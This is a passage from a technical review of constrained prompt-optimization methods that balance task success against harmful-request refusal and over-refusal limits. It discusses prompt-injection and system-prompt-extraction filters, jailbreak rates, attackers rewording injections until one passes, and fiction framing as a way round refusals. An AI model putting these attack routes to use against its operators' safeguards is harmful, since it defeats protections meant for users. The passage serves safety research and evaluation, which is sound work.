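The default step size $\beta$ is 4 and the cap $\lambda_{\max}$ is 10. A run on the agent tasks lasts up to six rounds, with a pool of six prompts, four parents per round and two children per parent. Because the pool starts with a single prompt, a full run produces about 40 rewrites. After the last round, the program returns the prompt with the highest $J$ under the final weights.

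The weights therefore determine which prompts survive and indicate to the rewriting model what to fix first. The older numerical methods have no counterpart to this second use. Dong and colleagues don't compare runs in which the rewriting model sees the weights with runs in which it doesn't, so it isn't clear how much seeing them helps beyond the written list of failures.

The default settings give candidates fairly similar chances of being selected as parents. With $\gamma = 1$ instead of the 10 in the earlier example, the first draw from the four invented candidates would pick P1, P2 and P3 about 28% of the time each, and P4 about 17% of the time instead of 0.2%.

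When the limit is strict, the weight can also rise much faster than it falls. If a prompt is allowed to fail on at most 5% of harmful requests, the slack cannot exceed 0.05, so the weight can fall by at most 0.20 a round but rise by up to 3.80.

### The update on four candidates

Suppose the pool holds only P1 to P4 and the rewriter finds nothing new. The failure limit is 0.05. P1 fails on 20% of harmful requests, so each time it leads, the weight rises by $4 \times 0.15 = 0.60$. P3 fails on 1%, so each time it leads, the weight falls by $4 \times 0.04 = 0.16$.

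| Round | Weight | Leading prompt | Failure rate | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | P3 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.84 | P1 | 0.20 | +0.60 |
| 3 | 1.44 | P3 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 1.28 | P3 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 1.12 | P3 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| 6 | 0.96 | P3 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| Final choice | 0.80 | P1 | 0.20 | |

After six rounds the program returns P1, whose failure rate is four times the permitted rate. If it had stopped one round earlier, with the weight at 0.96, it would have returned P3. Running more rounds doesn't help, because the weight keeps crossing 0.947, where P1 and P3 tie, and no weight selects P2. A smaller step size makes the swings in the weight smaller but doesn't fix this.

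The remedy takes little extra computation because the program has already measured every prompt against every limit. While the weights guide the search, the program can keep a separate record of the feasible prompt with the best task score, and return that prompt at the end. Here it would store P2 in round 1 and never replace it. The program has to update the record as it tests each prompt, because step 6 can drop a feasible prompt from a small pool before the search ends.

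Dong and colleagues may already do something like this. Their published algorithm doesn't check the limits before it returns a prompt, but they mention "feasibility gating" in their noise experiment. According to a figure caption, the search also returns the highest-scoring prompt when none meets a limit. This implies that it otherwise returns one that does.

A stored winner needs a fresh test, because among 40 prompts, some that fall just short of the limit will pass by luck.

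### What the convergence result assumes

The paper's convergence theorem doesn't rule out this cycle, because it assumes there is no duality gap and P2 creates one. The theorem also assumes that rewrites improve the penalised score on average, and that the best prompt in the pool always has some minimum chance of becoming a parent. For the error to shrink to zero, the weight must move in ever smaller steps over an unlimited number of rounds. On the agent tasks, the program takes at most six steps, all with the same $\beta$. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the shrinking steps as a condition of the theory, not of the program.

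The finite version of the bound is too loose to help at the default settings. With $m$ limits and $T$ rounds, its first term is

$$\frac{m\,\lambda_{\max}^2}{2T\beta} = \frac{3 \times 100}{2 \times 6 \times 4} = 6.25,$$

for three limits, and task scores only run from 0 to 1. The case for the method has to come from experiments.

### Six settings out of six

The main experiments use τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent must follow a company's policy and use its tools. They cover six settings, combining three domains (Airline, Retail and Telecom) with two task models (GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1). The objective is the share of tasks completed, subject to limits on transfers to a human agent, tool calls beyond those in a reference solution, and prompt length (at most 5,000 characters). None of these limits concerns harmful requests.

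The baselines received the same measurements. APO (also known as ProTeGi) and GEPA ranked prompts by a weighted score with a fixed weight of 1 on every cost. MOPO used no weights and favoured nondominated prompts.

| Method | Weights | Feasible settings, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | | 1 |
| APO | fixed at 1 | 1 |
| GEPA | fixed at 1 | 1 |
| MOPO | none | 0 |
| CAPO, every retained prompt eligible as a parent | adaptive | 3 |
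| CAPO, default | adaptive | 6 |

That result looks decisive, and the default version was also the only feasible method in all three domains with a smaller open model, Ministral-8B. In five of the six settings, the better of the feasible CAPO prompts completed more tasks than the starting prompt. According to the paper, it matched the starting prompt in the sixth, GPT-5.1 on Airline, but the results table shows a drop from 55% to 45%. The starting prompt broke two limits there, so some loss might be acceptable.

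A count of feasible settings doesn't show how close many results were to the limits. On Airline, which had only 20 evaluation tasks, CAPO with GPT-5-mini narrowly met the limit on extra tool calls (104.9 against a limit of 105). The standard error was about 9, so CAPO's prompt would be about as likely to fail as to pass on a new set of 20 tasks. MOPO's Telecom prompt for the same model met both behavioural limits but failed because it was 16 characters too long, which an operator could have fixed by deleting a sentence. The table counts this as a failure, the same as GEPA's Telecom prompt for GPT-5.1, which used 372% more tool calls than the reference against a limit of 80%.

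The result for the other CAPO variant also raises doubts about the claim. This variant adapts its weights by the same rule but picks parents differently, and it was feasible in three settings instead of six. Either parent selection matters a lot, which would be surprising because the default draw only slightly favors some parents over others, or single runs vary a lot.

### Was it the adaptive weights?

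Each fixed-weight baseline used a single, untuned setting. A weight of 1 has a very different effect on the transfer rate, which stays below 1 in most runs, than on extra tool use, which went as high as 4. An operator using fixed weights in practice would try several on the training tasks. APO and GEPA also generate prompts differently from CAPO, so the comparison changes both the search method and the weights. The paper describes no feasibility check for APO or GEPA. If CAPO returned its best feasible prompt while the baselines returned the prompt with the highest weighted score, part of the gap comes from that difference in final selection.

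The experiments don't include a run of CAPO itself with the weights fixed at 1. The closest substitute is the test of different step sizes, because a step of 0.5 changes the weights slowly.

| Step size | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | too many tool calls | too many transfers |
| 2 | too many tool calls | too many transfers |
| 4 | feasible | feasible |
| 8 | too many tool calls | feasible |

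Weights that adjusted slowly failed in both domains, which favours adaptation. But only a step size of 4 worked in both, and Dong and colleagues give that as their reason for making it the default. The step-size table's results at 4 are identical to the headline results, so if they chose the default this way, they chose it on the same tasks they used to report success. The operator now has to choose a step size instead of a weight, without knowing the right value in advance. Dong and colleagues tuned CAPO's step size but not the baselines' weights.

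In the Airline column, the prompts returned at step sizes of 0.5, 2 and 8 have identical scores on all four measures, so they are probably the same prompt. If a sixteenfold change in step size led to the same result, the success at 4 may be due more to one good rewrite than to better control of the weight. A separate run supports this explanation. With a slightly tighter limit on extra tool calls (100 instead of 105), the search found an Airline prompt that completed more tasks (50% against 45%) with far fewer extra calls (80.3 against 104.9).

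Some of the ablations are more convincing. Telling the rewriting model the limits without updating any weights produced prompts that missed at least one limit in each of the three domains. Sampling 4, 8 or 16 prompts in a single round also failed on Airline, so the gain doesn't come from having more prompts to choose from. EvoPrompt-GA, an evolutionary search with fixed weights of 1, failed on Airline and Retail, although its Retail prompt completed 67.5% of tasks, compared with 55% for CAPO's.

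Another ablation kept adaptive weights but based the updates on the number of violations instead of their size. It still produced feasible prompts in both domains tested, but completed only 22.5% of Telecom tasks, against 50% with the normal update, and 42.5% of Retail tasks, against 55%. So the size of the violation seems to matter more for task performance than for feasibility. Dong and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion by applying a tighter limit on tool calls, 70 instead of 250, to the finished Telecom prompts. Only CAPO's prompt meets it. That isn't a fair test of the count-based version, because its search only had to meet the limit of 250.

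### Noise and impossible limits

Dong and colleagues tested the method with inaccurate measurements by adding random noise to the cost estimates used for the weight updates and the feasibility check. They did not add noise to the scores used to rank the prompts. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the returned prompts broke a limit in Airline and Telecom but stayed within the limits in Retail. With a standard deviation of 2, they broke a limit in all three domains.

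This test is harsher than usual for a refusal rate. At a step size of 4, the usual sampling error on 100 harmful requests (about 0.02) changes the weight by 0.08, while an error of 0.5 changes it by 2. Ordinary sampling noise is therefore more likely to cause problems in the feasibility check than in the weights.

An impossible limit is the more serious problem. On Airline, with a limit of 50 on extra tool calls, no prompt in the search complied, and the weight climbed to its cap of 10. The returned prompt still had 91.8% extra calls, and transfers to a human rose to 95 per 100 conversations, against a limit of 35. Transferring the customer is an easy way to use fewer tools, so the heavy weight on extra tool calls probably drove up transfers. In another Airline run, with nine limits, the weights on easy limits settled near zero, as they should, but violations on tool use and wordiness persisted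 while their weights grew.

The same thing could happen with refusals if no prompt can meet both a minimum refusal rate and a limit on over-refusal. Both weights would climb to 10 and stay there. The program would then be running a fixed-weight search in which each point of either refusal measure counts as much as ten points of task score, a ratio the operator did not choose. A weight stuck at the cap should be a reason to stop the run and review the limits.

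### What the chatbot test says about refusals

The experiment closest to the subject of refusals is the one with the school-mathematics chatbot from the first section. It set four limits: at most 5% failures on harmful requests, 12% refusals of harmless ones, 15% overlong answers and 10% errors in counting letters. The results were:

| Prompt | Maths correct | Harmful requests not refused | Harmless requests refused | Overlong answers | All limits met? |
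|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 93.0% | 0.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | no |
| APO | 88.3% | 1.6% | 12.5% | 1.6% | no |
| GEPA | 92.2% | 0.8% | 15.6% | 5.5% | no |
| MOPO | 89.1% | 1.6% | 13.3% | 0.8% | no |
| CAPO, every prompt eligible | 92.2% | 3.1% | 10.2% | 0% | yes |
| CAPO, default | 89.8% | 0% | 7.8% | 0.8% | yes |

The starting prompt already met the limit on harmful requests, with one failure in 128, but missed the limits on over-refusal and answer length. The search therefore had to make the model less cautious and more concise, so this experiment is weak evidence on whether adaptive weights can restore refusals that a search has lost. It does show that a prompt can cut over-refusal by more than half without more failures on the harmful requests tested. The baselines were again close, and APO missed only the over-refusal limit, by one request.

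The search may have introduced a weakness that the test missed. The winning prompt tells the model to answer requests framed as educational, hypothetical or fictional with specific, actionable examples, provided that the examples can't be used for harm. It also tells the model to reformulate borderline requests instead of refusing them. Attackers often disguise harmful requests as fiction, but the harmful requests in the test came from AdvBench, which consists mostly of blunt instructions.

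In one other run, which lasted 12 rounds with a failure limit of 5%, the weight on harmful requests did keep rising while the failure rate fell, as the method intends. The paper shows this result only as a graph. It also has no fixed-weight run for comparison, so the same rewriter might have made the same repairs with a constant weight.

A privacy task also had a single limit, on failures to follow formatting and other instructions. Both CAPO versions met it, with quality scores of 78.2 and 78.9. APO, with its fixed weights, also met it and had almost the same quality score, 77.1.

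### A rewriter that learns

In the standard method, the rewriting model is frozen. Dong and colleagues also built a version called DCAPO, which trains the rewriter, a small open model, but leaves the agent that serves customers unchanged. The rewriter first learns to imitate successful edits from earlier CAPO runs. It then writes several children for the same parent, and the program tests them all. Training makes edits more likely if they score higher on $J$ than their siblings under the current weights. High-scoring children join the pool.

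DCAPO found feasible prompts in all three domains with both agents tested, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The comparison method trained the agent itself under fixed penalties. With the smaller agent, each of its two penalty settings was feasible in only one domain. With the larger agent, both settings were feasible in all three, but under the stricter one the agent completed only 0%, 12.5% and 2.5% of tasks in the three domains, down from 15%, 45% and 25% before training. This agrees with the other evidence that a heavy fixed penalty during training makes an agent more compliant but less useful. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive weights, because DCAPO also trains a different model for a different job.

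On Airline, a rewriter trained only to imitate earlier edits produced a prompt with 131% extra tool calls, above the 105% limit. Practice with feedback reduced this to 61%, with the same share of tasks completed. A rewriter trained on Telecom also reduced extra tool calls in Retail and Airline, but still exceeded the limit in both.

### Oscillation and how engineers damp it

Weight cycling is an old problem in training. *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021) explains the cause. The weight grows at every step while the output breaks the limit, so it is still large when the output first complies. It keeps pushing the output further inside the limit until the weight falls to zero. The limit then has no influence, so the output drifts back across it and the cycle repeats.

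Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as the behaviour of a badly tuned integral controller, which acts on the running total of past errors. A heater built this way would keep warming a hot room until the hot hours had cancelled out the cold ones. Their solution borrows the other two parts of the PID controller, which is standard in engineering. If $e_t = C_t - \tau$ is the violation in round $t$, the weight becomes

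$$\lambda_t = K_I \sum_{s \le t} e_s + K_P\, e_t + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1}),$$

with a floor at zero. The proportional term, $K_P e_t$, responds to the current violation and disappears as soon as the violation does. The derivative term responds to the trend, so the weight can start rising before a violation becomes large. On simulated robots, the extra terms damped the swings and greatly reduced the violations.

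Smaller steps don't fix the problem. In the simplest example that Li and colleagues analyse, each update multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, so the updates move away from the solution however small the steps are. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, found that momentum, a common way of smoothing numerical updates, doesn't fix the problem either, but a controller with integral and proportional terms does. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a controller that also estimates outside disturbances and includes the earlier update rules as special cases.

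None of this would stop the cycle among the four candidates. The weight settles only if the running total stops changing, which requires the leading prompt to be exactly on the limit. P1 is always 0.15 over the limit and P3 is always 0.04 under it. Adding a proportional term with $K_P = 4$ to CAPO's usual step makes the cycle worse, with weights of 1.00, 0.68, 2.04, 1.12, 0.96, 0.80, 2.16. Damping works when a small change in the weight causes a small change in behaviour, but on a list of finished prompts it causes either no change or a jump.

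A proportional term could help with a different problem, in which the weight stays high after the prompt has become safe. In a six-round search, this is more likely than a full cycle. Suppose the leading prompt fails on 40% of harmful requests in each of the first three rounds. The weight rises by 1.40 a round, from 1.00 to 5.20. If the fourth round then produces a prompt with a 1% failure rate, the weight falls by only 0.16 a round and ends at 4.72. The program would still be trading almost five points of task score for one point of refusal rate, even though it had already solved the safety problem. With $K_I = 1$ and $K_P = 4$, the weight would rise faster in the first round (to 2.75 instead of 2.40) but end at 1.77. Nobody appears to have tried this in a prompt search.

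### Adaptive weights outside prompt search

The methods closest to CAPO also use adaptive weights but change something other than the prompt. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, study steering vectors, which shift a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations and can weaken its refusals as a side effect. Their method removes the part of the vector that weakens refusals, with adaptive weights on two limits, that the vector must keep its intended effect and must not increase refusals of harmless requests. On one model, steering had raised the average success rate of jailbreaks from 24.5% to 35.0%, and the repaired vector lowered it to 15.7%. Because the problem isn't convex, they can't guarantee that the result meets the limits exactly, but they report that it comes close.

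*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model frozen and chooses among its replies. It calculates the weight once, on a small calibration set, and keeps it fixed. This avoids oscillation, but the same calculation on the four candidates gives a weight of 0.947, which wouldn't select P2 either. *HIPO* (2026) instead trains the model, using an adaptive weight to keep its compliance with its system prompt above a minimum.

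A fair comparison between adaptive and fixed weights exists for training but not for prompts. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a small model that reads images and text, with limits of 10% on harmful help and 10% on over-refusal. In one adaptive run, the weight on harm rose to 2.0 and then settled at about 1.4, and the trained model gave harmful replies to 7.6% of new attacks. A run with the weight fixed at 2 reached 8.1%, a statistically indistinguishable result. With the weight fixed at 1.42, where the adaptive run had ended, the rate was 12.0%, about the same as with no limit.

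The right fixed weight can do as well as an adaptive one, and the final value of an adaptive run may not be the right weight. Adapting had the advantage of finding the weight in a single run, but the benefit wasn't dependable. Over three repetitions, the adaptive limit cut harmful replies by 5.7, 4.6 and 0.2 percentage points.

Han also tried a plain safety instruction with no training. It reduced harmful replies to 5.0% but raised refusals of harmless queries from 3% to 25%. A prompt search with adaptive weights therefore also needs a limit on over-refusal.

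The more important finding for prompts is that a judge's errors shift the limit an adaptive weight enforces. The weight responds to the judge's average, so if the judge overstates a rate by $b$, a weight that settles enforces a true rate of $\tau - b$ instead of $\tau$. One of Han's scoring models overstated refusals by 0.16, so the trained model would have needed a refusal rate below zero to meet the limit of 0.10. The weight on over-refusal kept climbing, although the true rate was about 2%, and pushed the model away from refusing anything. On a larger model that already met both limits, training with the same scoring model raised harmful replies from 3.7% to 4.7%. Correcting the scores with a few hundred labelled replies fixed the problem. Over three runs on the small model, harmful replies averaged 4.8% with the correction and 7.6% without it.

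Han's argument depends only on the update rule, so it also applies to CAPO. If the failure limit is 5% and the judge misses three failures in every hundred requests, the weight would settle when the true failure rate is 8%. If the judge instead reports six failures too many per hundred, the weight would rise to its cap even if the model refused every request. Checking the judge against a sample of hand-labelled replies before the search starts would reveal either error.

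## Experiments with minimum safety rates and safety-first ordering

A program can reject every prompt that breaks a limit, instead of adjusting a penalty weight until the leading prompt settles near that limit. It then has to use a test of limited size to decide which prompts break the limit. Jawad and colleagues' study of prompts for filters, the source of CPS and CRISP, is the most thorough test of this rule on prompts. There is much less evidence on safety-first ordering, and it mostly comes from programs that choose something other than prompts.

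### Why a measured rate is not enough

A prompt can meet a limit by luck even when its true rate is well outside it. With a limit of 5% failures and a test of 100 harmful requests, a prompt with a true failure rate of 8% will pass about 18% of the time. If a program gives 20 such prompts separate tests, at least one will almost certainly pass. *ESPO* (2026) describes the same problem with task scores, where noise can determine which prompt scores highest when a program compares about 10 prompts on about 30 examples. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that refusals of harmless requests exceeded a limit on new data, even though the filter thresholds had been tuned to keep them within it.

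A confidence bound replaces the measured rate with the highest true rate that is still plausible. If the limit is 5% and the operator accepts a 10% chance of passing a bad prompt, a single prompt may fail on at most 1 of the 100 requests. P3 passes with one failure, and P2 is rejected with four. With 20 candidates, each one can have only a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly if the total is to stay within 10%. At that level, even a prompt with no failures has an upper bound of 5.2%, which is above the limit, so no prompt can pass without a longer test.

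### Certifying a list of prompts

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) appears to be the first paper to apply such bounds to prompts. Its method computes an upper bound on the risk of each prompt in a prewritten list, discards those whose bound exceeds the limit, and picks the best performer from the rest.

One chatbot experiment compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 user queries. The safety limit required, with 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of replies have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. The prompt with the highest helpfulness score broke this limit on new queries, while the most helpful prompt among those that had passed stayed within it. When asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the chatbot suggested a bomb when using the first prompt and refused when using the second. Both prompts describe a friendly, helpful chatbot and neither mentions safety, so an operator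 could not have predicted the difference by reading them.

CPS applies the same idea to prompts that a program has written. Jawad and colleagues put 20% of their data into a training set, 60% into a certification set and 20% into a final test. CPS then works as follows:

1. Draw 20 random samples from the training set and run GEPA on each, which gives 20 prompts.
2. Run every prompt on the attacks in the certification set and compute an upper bound on its missed-attack rate, allowing each prompt a 0.5% chance of error.
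3. Discard every prompt whose bound is above the limit.
4. Return the survivor that lets through the most harmless messages, or nothing if there are no survivors.

The bounds are valid because the prompts were written without using the certification set. CRISP loses this separation because it uses the bounds to choose which prompts to make more permissive and which to make stricter. After several rounds, the prompts could overfit to the attacks in the certification set, making their scores misleadingly good.

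CRISP guards against this with a reusable holdout, which lets it consult the same test data many times while revealing very little about them. It first computes a bound from the training attacks and, if that is above the limit, rejects the prompt without consulting the certification set. Otherwise, it computes a second bound from the certification attacks. If the second bound is lower than the first, CRISP returns only the first to the search, which reveals only that the prompt passed the check. If not, it returns a rounded estimate with a safety margin added and counts this disclosure against a budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

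The rewriting model sees examples only from the training set. CRISP doesn't use the harmless certification messages at all until it picks the winner.

Every check also makes the next one stricter, which matters on small datasets. The Deepset dataset, for example, has only 58 training attacks. Under CRISP's formula with a 10% limit, no prompt can pass after the program has checked four, even one that catches all 58 attacks.

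### Results for CPS and CRISP

The four datasets cover three filtering tasks. BIPIA contains documents with hidden instructions, and Deepset contains messages that try to directly override a model's instructions. The other two contain replies that leak a system prompt or disclose private information. Jawad and colleagues tested limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on BIPIA and Deepset, using two models as the filter. They tested only the 30% limit on the other two datasets.

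Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the final test. The table gives the share of attacks missed and then the share of harmless messages allowed.

| Filter model | Limit | BIPIA, CPS | BIPIA, CRISP | Deepset, CPS | Deepset, CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 10% | 6% / 84% | 2% / 58% | none | 2% / 83% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 20% | 12% / 86% | 11% / 86% | 5% / 97% | 13% / 95% |
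| gpt-4o-mini | 30% | 25% / 88% | 20% / 86% | 16% / 96% | 11% / 96% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | none | 1% / 78% | none | 4% / 94% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 20% | none | 14% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 5% / 99% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 30% | 17% / 86% | 18% / 89% | 15% / 100% | 9% / 100% |

CRISP found a prompt in all twelve settings and CPS in eight. Looser limits generally let the filter allow more harmless messages. The largest change was for CRISP on BIPIA with gpt-4o-mini, where the share allowed rose from 58% at a 10% limit to 86% at a 30% limit.

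That rise overstates the effect of a strict limit on harmless messages. At the 10% limit, CPS found a prompt for the same model and dataset that allowed 84% of harmless messages, so CRISP's 58% is due more to a poor search than to the limit. With CPS, tightening the limit from 30% to 10% reduced the share of harmless messages allowed by only four points.

CRISP's advantage over CPS in finding a passing prompt doesn't seem to come from testing more prompts (up to 41, against 20 for CPS). Jawad and colleagues reran CRISP on BIPIA with gpt-5.4-mini and a 20% limit, one of the settings in which CPS found no passing prompt. The starting prompt could not be certified, but the first rewrite could, though it allowed only 50% of harmless messages. After ten rounds and 20 candidates, CRISP chose a prompt that allowed 83%, and it still chose that prompt after 40 rounds.

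The experiment was also repeated on 50 random divisions of the BIPIA data. With missed attacks limited to 20%, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 divisions, and all 49 prompts met the limit on the test data. With a 30% limit, it certified a prompt in all 50, and all of them met the limit. The method is guaranteed to succeed only 90% of the time, and the average missed-attack rates were 9% and 15%, about half of what the limits allowed. The bounds are therefore conservative, and a less conservative method could probably let more harmless messages through. Because all 50 divisions came from the same collection, the experiment tests how results vary between random divisions, not how well the prompts handle new kinds of attack.

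The 30% limit made little difference on the two datasets of leaked information. Three ordinary optimizers met it even though they did not enforce it. One of them, MIPROv2, missed 13% of the disclosures of private information, while CPS missed 15%. Both allowed 97% of harmless replies.

### The missing comparison with weights

Jawad and colleagues did not compare their limits with a tuned weighted penalty. The ordinary optimizers are the closest comparison, because they maximise accuracy, which is equivalent to a weighted score. If the data contain $m$ attacks and $b$ harmless messages, accuracy ranks prompts by the share of harmless messages allowed minus $m/b$ times the share of attacks missed. The weight $m/b$ is about 1 on BIPIA's training data and 0.78 on Deepset's.

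At a weight of 1, GEPA's BIPIA prompt for gpt-4o-mini scores $0.90 - 0.33 = 0.57$. The prompt that CPS chose under the 10% limit scores $0.84 - 0.06 = 0.78$. This is much higher on the same score that GEPA was maximising, so the choice of rule can't be the main reason CPS did better. CPS selected from 20 GEPA runs using 1,800 certification messages, while the baseline was a single run on the training data. A fair test of the rules would rank the same 20 prompts using several weights and several limits. This would require almost no extra work, since CPS has already measured both rates for every prompt.

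The limits are also loose by the standards of most safety work, for example allowing a filter to miss 10% of attacks. With 20 candidates and the same confidence level, certifying a prompt at a 1% miss rate would take at least 528 attacks, even with no misses. That is more than three times the number in Deepset's certification set.

### What a certificate does not cover

The guarantee holds only if future messages resemble the certification set. A new type of attack or an update to the filter model can invalidate it. Zollo and colleagues offer a partial remedy when the operator has examples of the new queries but no scores for the replies. Their method estimates how much more common each kind of query has become and adjusts the bound.

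They tried this on a set of deliberately harmful queries, with a limit on the median toxicity score. The unadjusted bound was 0.00078, slightly below the true value of 0.00083. The adjusted bound was 0.0154, which was valid but nearly 19 times the true value. This kind of adjustment isn't possible for attacks that nobody has seen yet.

Jawad and colleagues also tested an attacker who keeps trying. They took 30 attacks from BIPIA and allowed up to 100 reworded versions of each. With GEPA's prompt, at least one version got past the filter for 80% of the attacks. With CRISP's prompt for the 10% limit, this happened for at most two of the 30 attacks (7%). But in the main results, CRISP's prompt for this limit also blocked 42% of harmless messages, so part of its resistance probably comes from blocking so much.

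A bound accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for mistakes in the labels. This is a small problem for a filter, which either blocks a known attack or doesn't. For a chatbot, another model usually has to judge whether each reply was a refusal. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses what happens when a program samples many replies, removes those that a safety model flags and returns the one with the highest reward. If the harmful replies that slip through tend to have the highest rewards, sampling more replies makes the result worse. In the extreme case, where 1% of replies are harmful, pass the safety model and outscore every safe reply, the program returns a harmful reply 63% of the time when it samples 100 replies and 99% of the time when it samples 500.

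They studied replies, but a minimum refusal rate has the same structure. Suppose the judge counts evasive but harmful answers as refusals. A prompt that produces many of these answers will meet the minimum, and if dropping its safety instructions raised its task score, it may well rank first among the prompts that pass. If each of 41 candidates had the same 1% chance of being such a prompt, the search would return one about a third of the time.

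### When no prompt passes

CPS returned no prompt in four settings, for reasons that suggest different remedies. On Deepset with gpt-4o-mini and a 10% limit, the likely cause was too few certification attacks. CPS uses the same 20 prompts at every limit, so the pool already contained the prompt it chose at the 20% limit, which missed only 5% of the attacks in the final test. But to pass at 10% with 149 certification attacks, a prompt could miss at most five (3.4%). With the 903 attacks in BIPIA, it could miss up to 67 (7.4%). More certification attacks might have been enough to certify a prompt from the existing Deepset pool.

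On BIPIA with gpt-5.4-mini, the prompts in the pool were too permissive. GEPA optimizes for accuracy, and its baseline run with this model produced a prompt that missed 40% of attacks. A longer test would not have made such prompts safe, but CRISP's instruction to block the missed attacks solved the problem in one rewrite.

The operator's best choice in the meantime depends on what happens without a new prompt. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system for a company's security team in which an agent reads alerts and closes the false alarms, following written instructions that a program revises. The program may deploy only a version that caught every real threat in the search data. If no version did, human analysts handle the alerts as before, which leaves them with more work but doesn't let a threat through. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for an agent's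 actions. If every candidate action breaks a safety constraint, the agent stops. A chatbot may have no such safe default. If no new prompt passes and the operator keeps the old one, it may be worse than all the new ones.

REFINE was the only method tested that caught every threat in the search data for all four types of alert. On later alerts, it caught every threat for three types but only 80.7% for the fourth, where the other self-revising methods caught between 49% and 58%. Its perfect record on the search data was weak evidence of future performance, because two of the four search sets contained only eight and nine real threats. An agent that catches all eight threats in a set could plausibly miss up to 31% of future ones, even if the alerts don't change.

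Chen and colleagues argue that penalties and feasibility rules don't work on text because a single edit can abruptly change the share of threats caught. They say that no penalty weight therefore stays right for long, and that a rule that ranks versions by violation discards accurate ones that almost pass. These problems call for care when choosing parents, but they don't rule out using a large shortfall penalty to pick the winner from a finished list. REFINE itself keeps some versions that fail the requirement as possible parents and applies the requirement strictly at the end.

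Some production systems reject violations earlier. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes an evolutionary prompt search that removes prompts violating business rules, or gives them zero fitness, before selecting parents. The same rules also guide the writing of the first prompts, so rejection is less likely to empty the pool.

### Making safety the objective

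An operator can reverse the roles of the two scores by setting a minimum for usefulness and making the prompt as safe as possible within it. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, did this to protect system prompts from users who try to extract them. Their program adds a short text, called a shield, to the end of the system prompt. It writes five shields, scores them, shows the best ones so far to a language model and asks for five more, over ten rounds. The score is

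$$L + 100 \max\{0,\; 0.9 - U\},$$

where lower is better. $L$ measures how much of the system prompt the most successful of 50 attacks recovers, smoothed so that the other attacks count a little. $U$ compares the model's ordinary answers with reference answers and equals 1 if the shield makes them neither closer nor further away.

Jawad and Brunel call the minimum a hard constraint. The formula instead penalizes shortfalls, but with a weight large enough to have nearly the same effect. Values of $L$ can differ by at most 1, so a shield that falls short of the minimum by more than 0.01 ranks below every shield that meets it.

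The shields worked well against attacks that the search had not used. In one set of 59 attacks on realistic system prompts, GPT-4.1-mini revealed the content 59% of the time without protection, 51% with a plain instruction not to reveal it and 5% with an optimized shield. The rates for GPT-5-mini were 42%, 28% and 8%. Average usefulness was between 99.7% and 114.8% of its original level, far above the 90% minimum. Either the shields had little effect on ordinary answers or the measure, which compares the overall meaning of two texts, was too coarse to detect an effect. These results suggest that the search works, but the safety and usefulness scores conflicted too little to provide much evidence about which rule is best.

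Applied to the four invented candidates, the reversed rule makes these choices:

| Minimum task score | Selected prompt | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 or less | P4 | 1.00 |
| above 0.20, up to 0.72 | P3 | 0.99 |
| above 0.72, up to 0.74 | P2 | 0.96 |
| above 0.74, up to 0.90 | P1 | 0.80 |

A modest minimum task score rules out P4, which strict safety-first ordering would pick. But the rule guarantees only usefulness, so an operator who requires a task score of 0.75 gets P1, which has a 20% failure rate, and the program gives no warning. The rule suits cases like prompt extraction, where the operator knows how much usefulness to protect but has no obvious limit for acceptable leakage.

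Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, also argue against treating safety as a mere condition. Their program revises a coding agent's whole set-up, including its prompts, tools and control code, and scores the resulting code for function and security. It runs several searches side by side with different weights. Each one looks for the smallest value of

$$\max\{w_1(T^* - T),\; w_2(S^* - S)\},$$

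where $T$ and $S$ are the two scores and $T^*$ and $S^*$ are the best values seen so far. Because only the larger weighted shortfall counts, this formula can reach candidates that a weighted sum can't. With the refusal rate as $S$, it selects P2 whenever $w_2$ is between 0.8 and 4.5 times $w_1$.

The program finally chooses the candidate with the highest value for the lower of its two scores. Among the invented candidates, it chooses P1, whose lower score is 0.80, compared with 0.74 for P2. This rule treats refusing 80% of harmful requests as equal to doing 80% of tasks, which few operators would accept for a chatbot.

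Yu and colleagues found that a weighted sum did worse than their full method. They attribute the gap to combining the searches with other features, such as handling general and task-specific edits separately, and not to the formula alone. Function and security also tended to improve together on their benchmarks, so there was little to trade off under any rule.

### Ranking by safety first

No published prompt search appears to rank every candidate strictly by safety and use the task score only to break ties, and none compares that rule with a limit or a weighted penalty. The case for safety-first ordering in prompt search therefore rests on theory and on evidence from other fields.

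REFINE uses a rule close to safety-first ordering, though not under that name. It picks the most accurate instructions among those that caught every threat. Safety-first ordering would make the same choice whenever at least one version caught them all. On one type of alert, accuracy on the search data rose from 21.7% to 90.7% with no threats missed. But catching every threat is easy when the test contains only eight, and on a much longer test a prompt like P4 might be the only one to do so.

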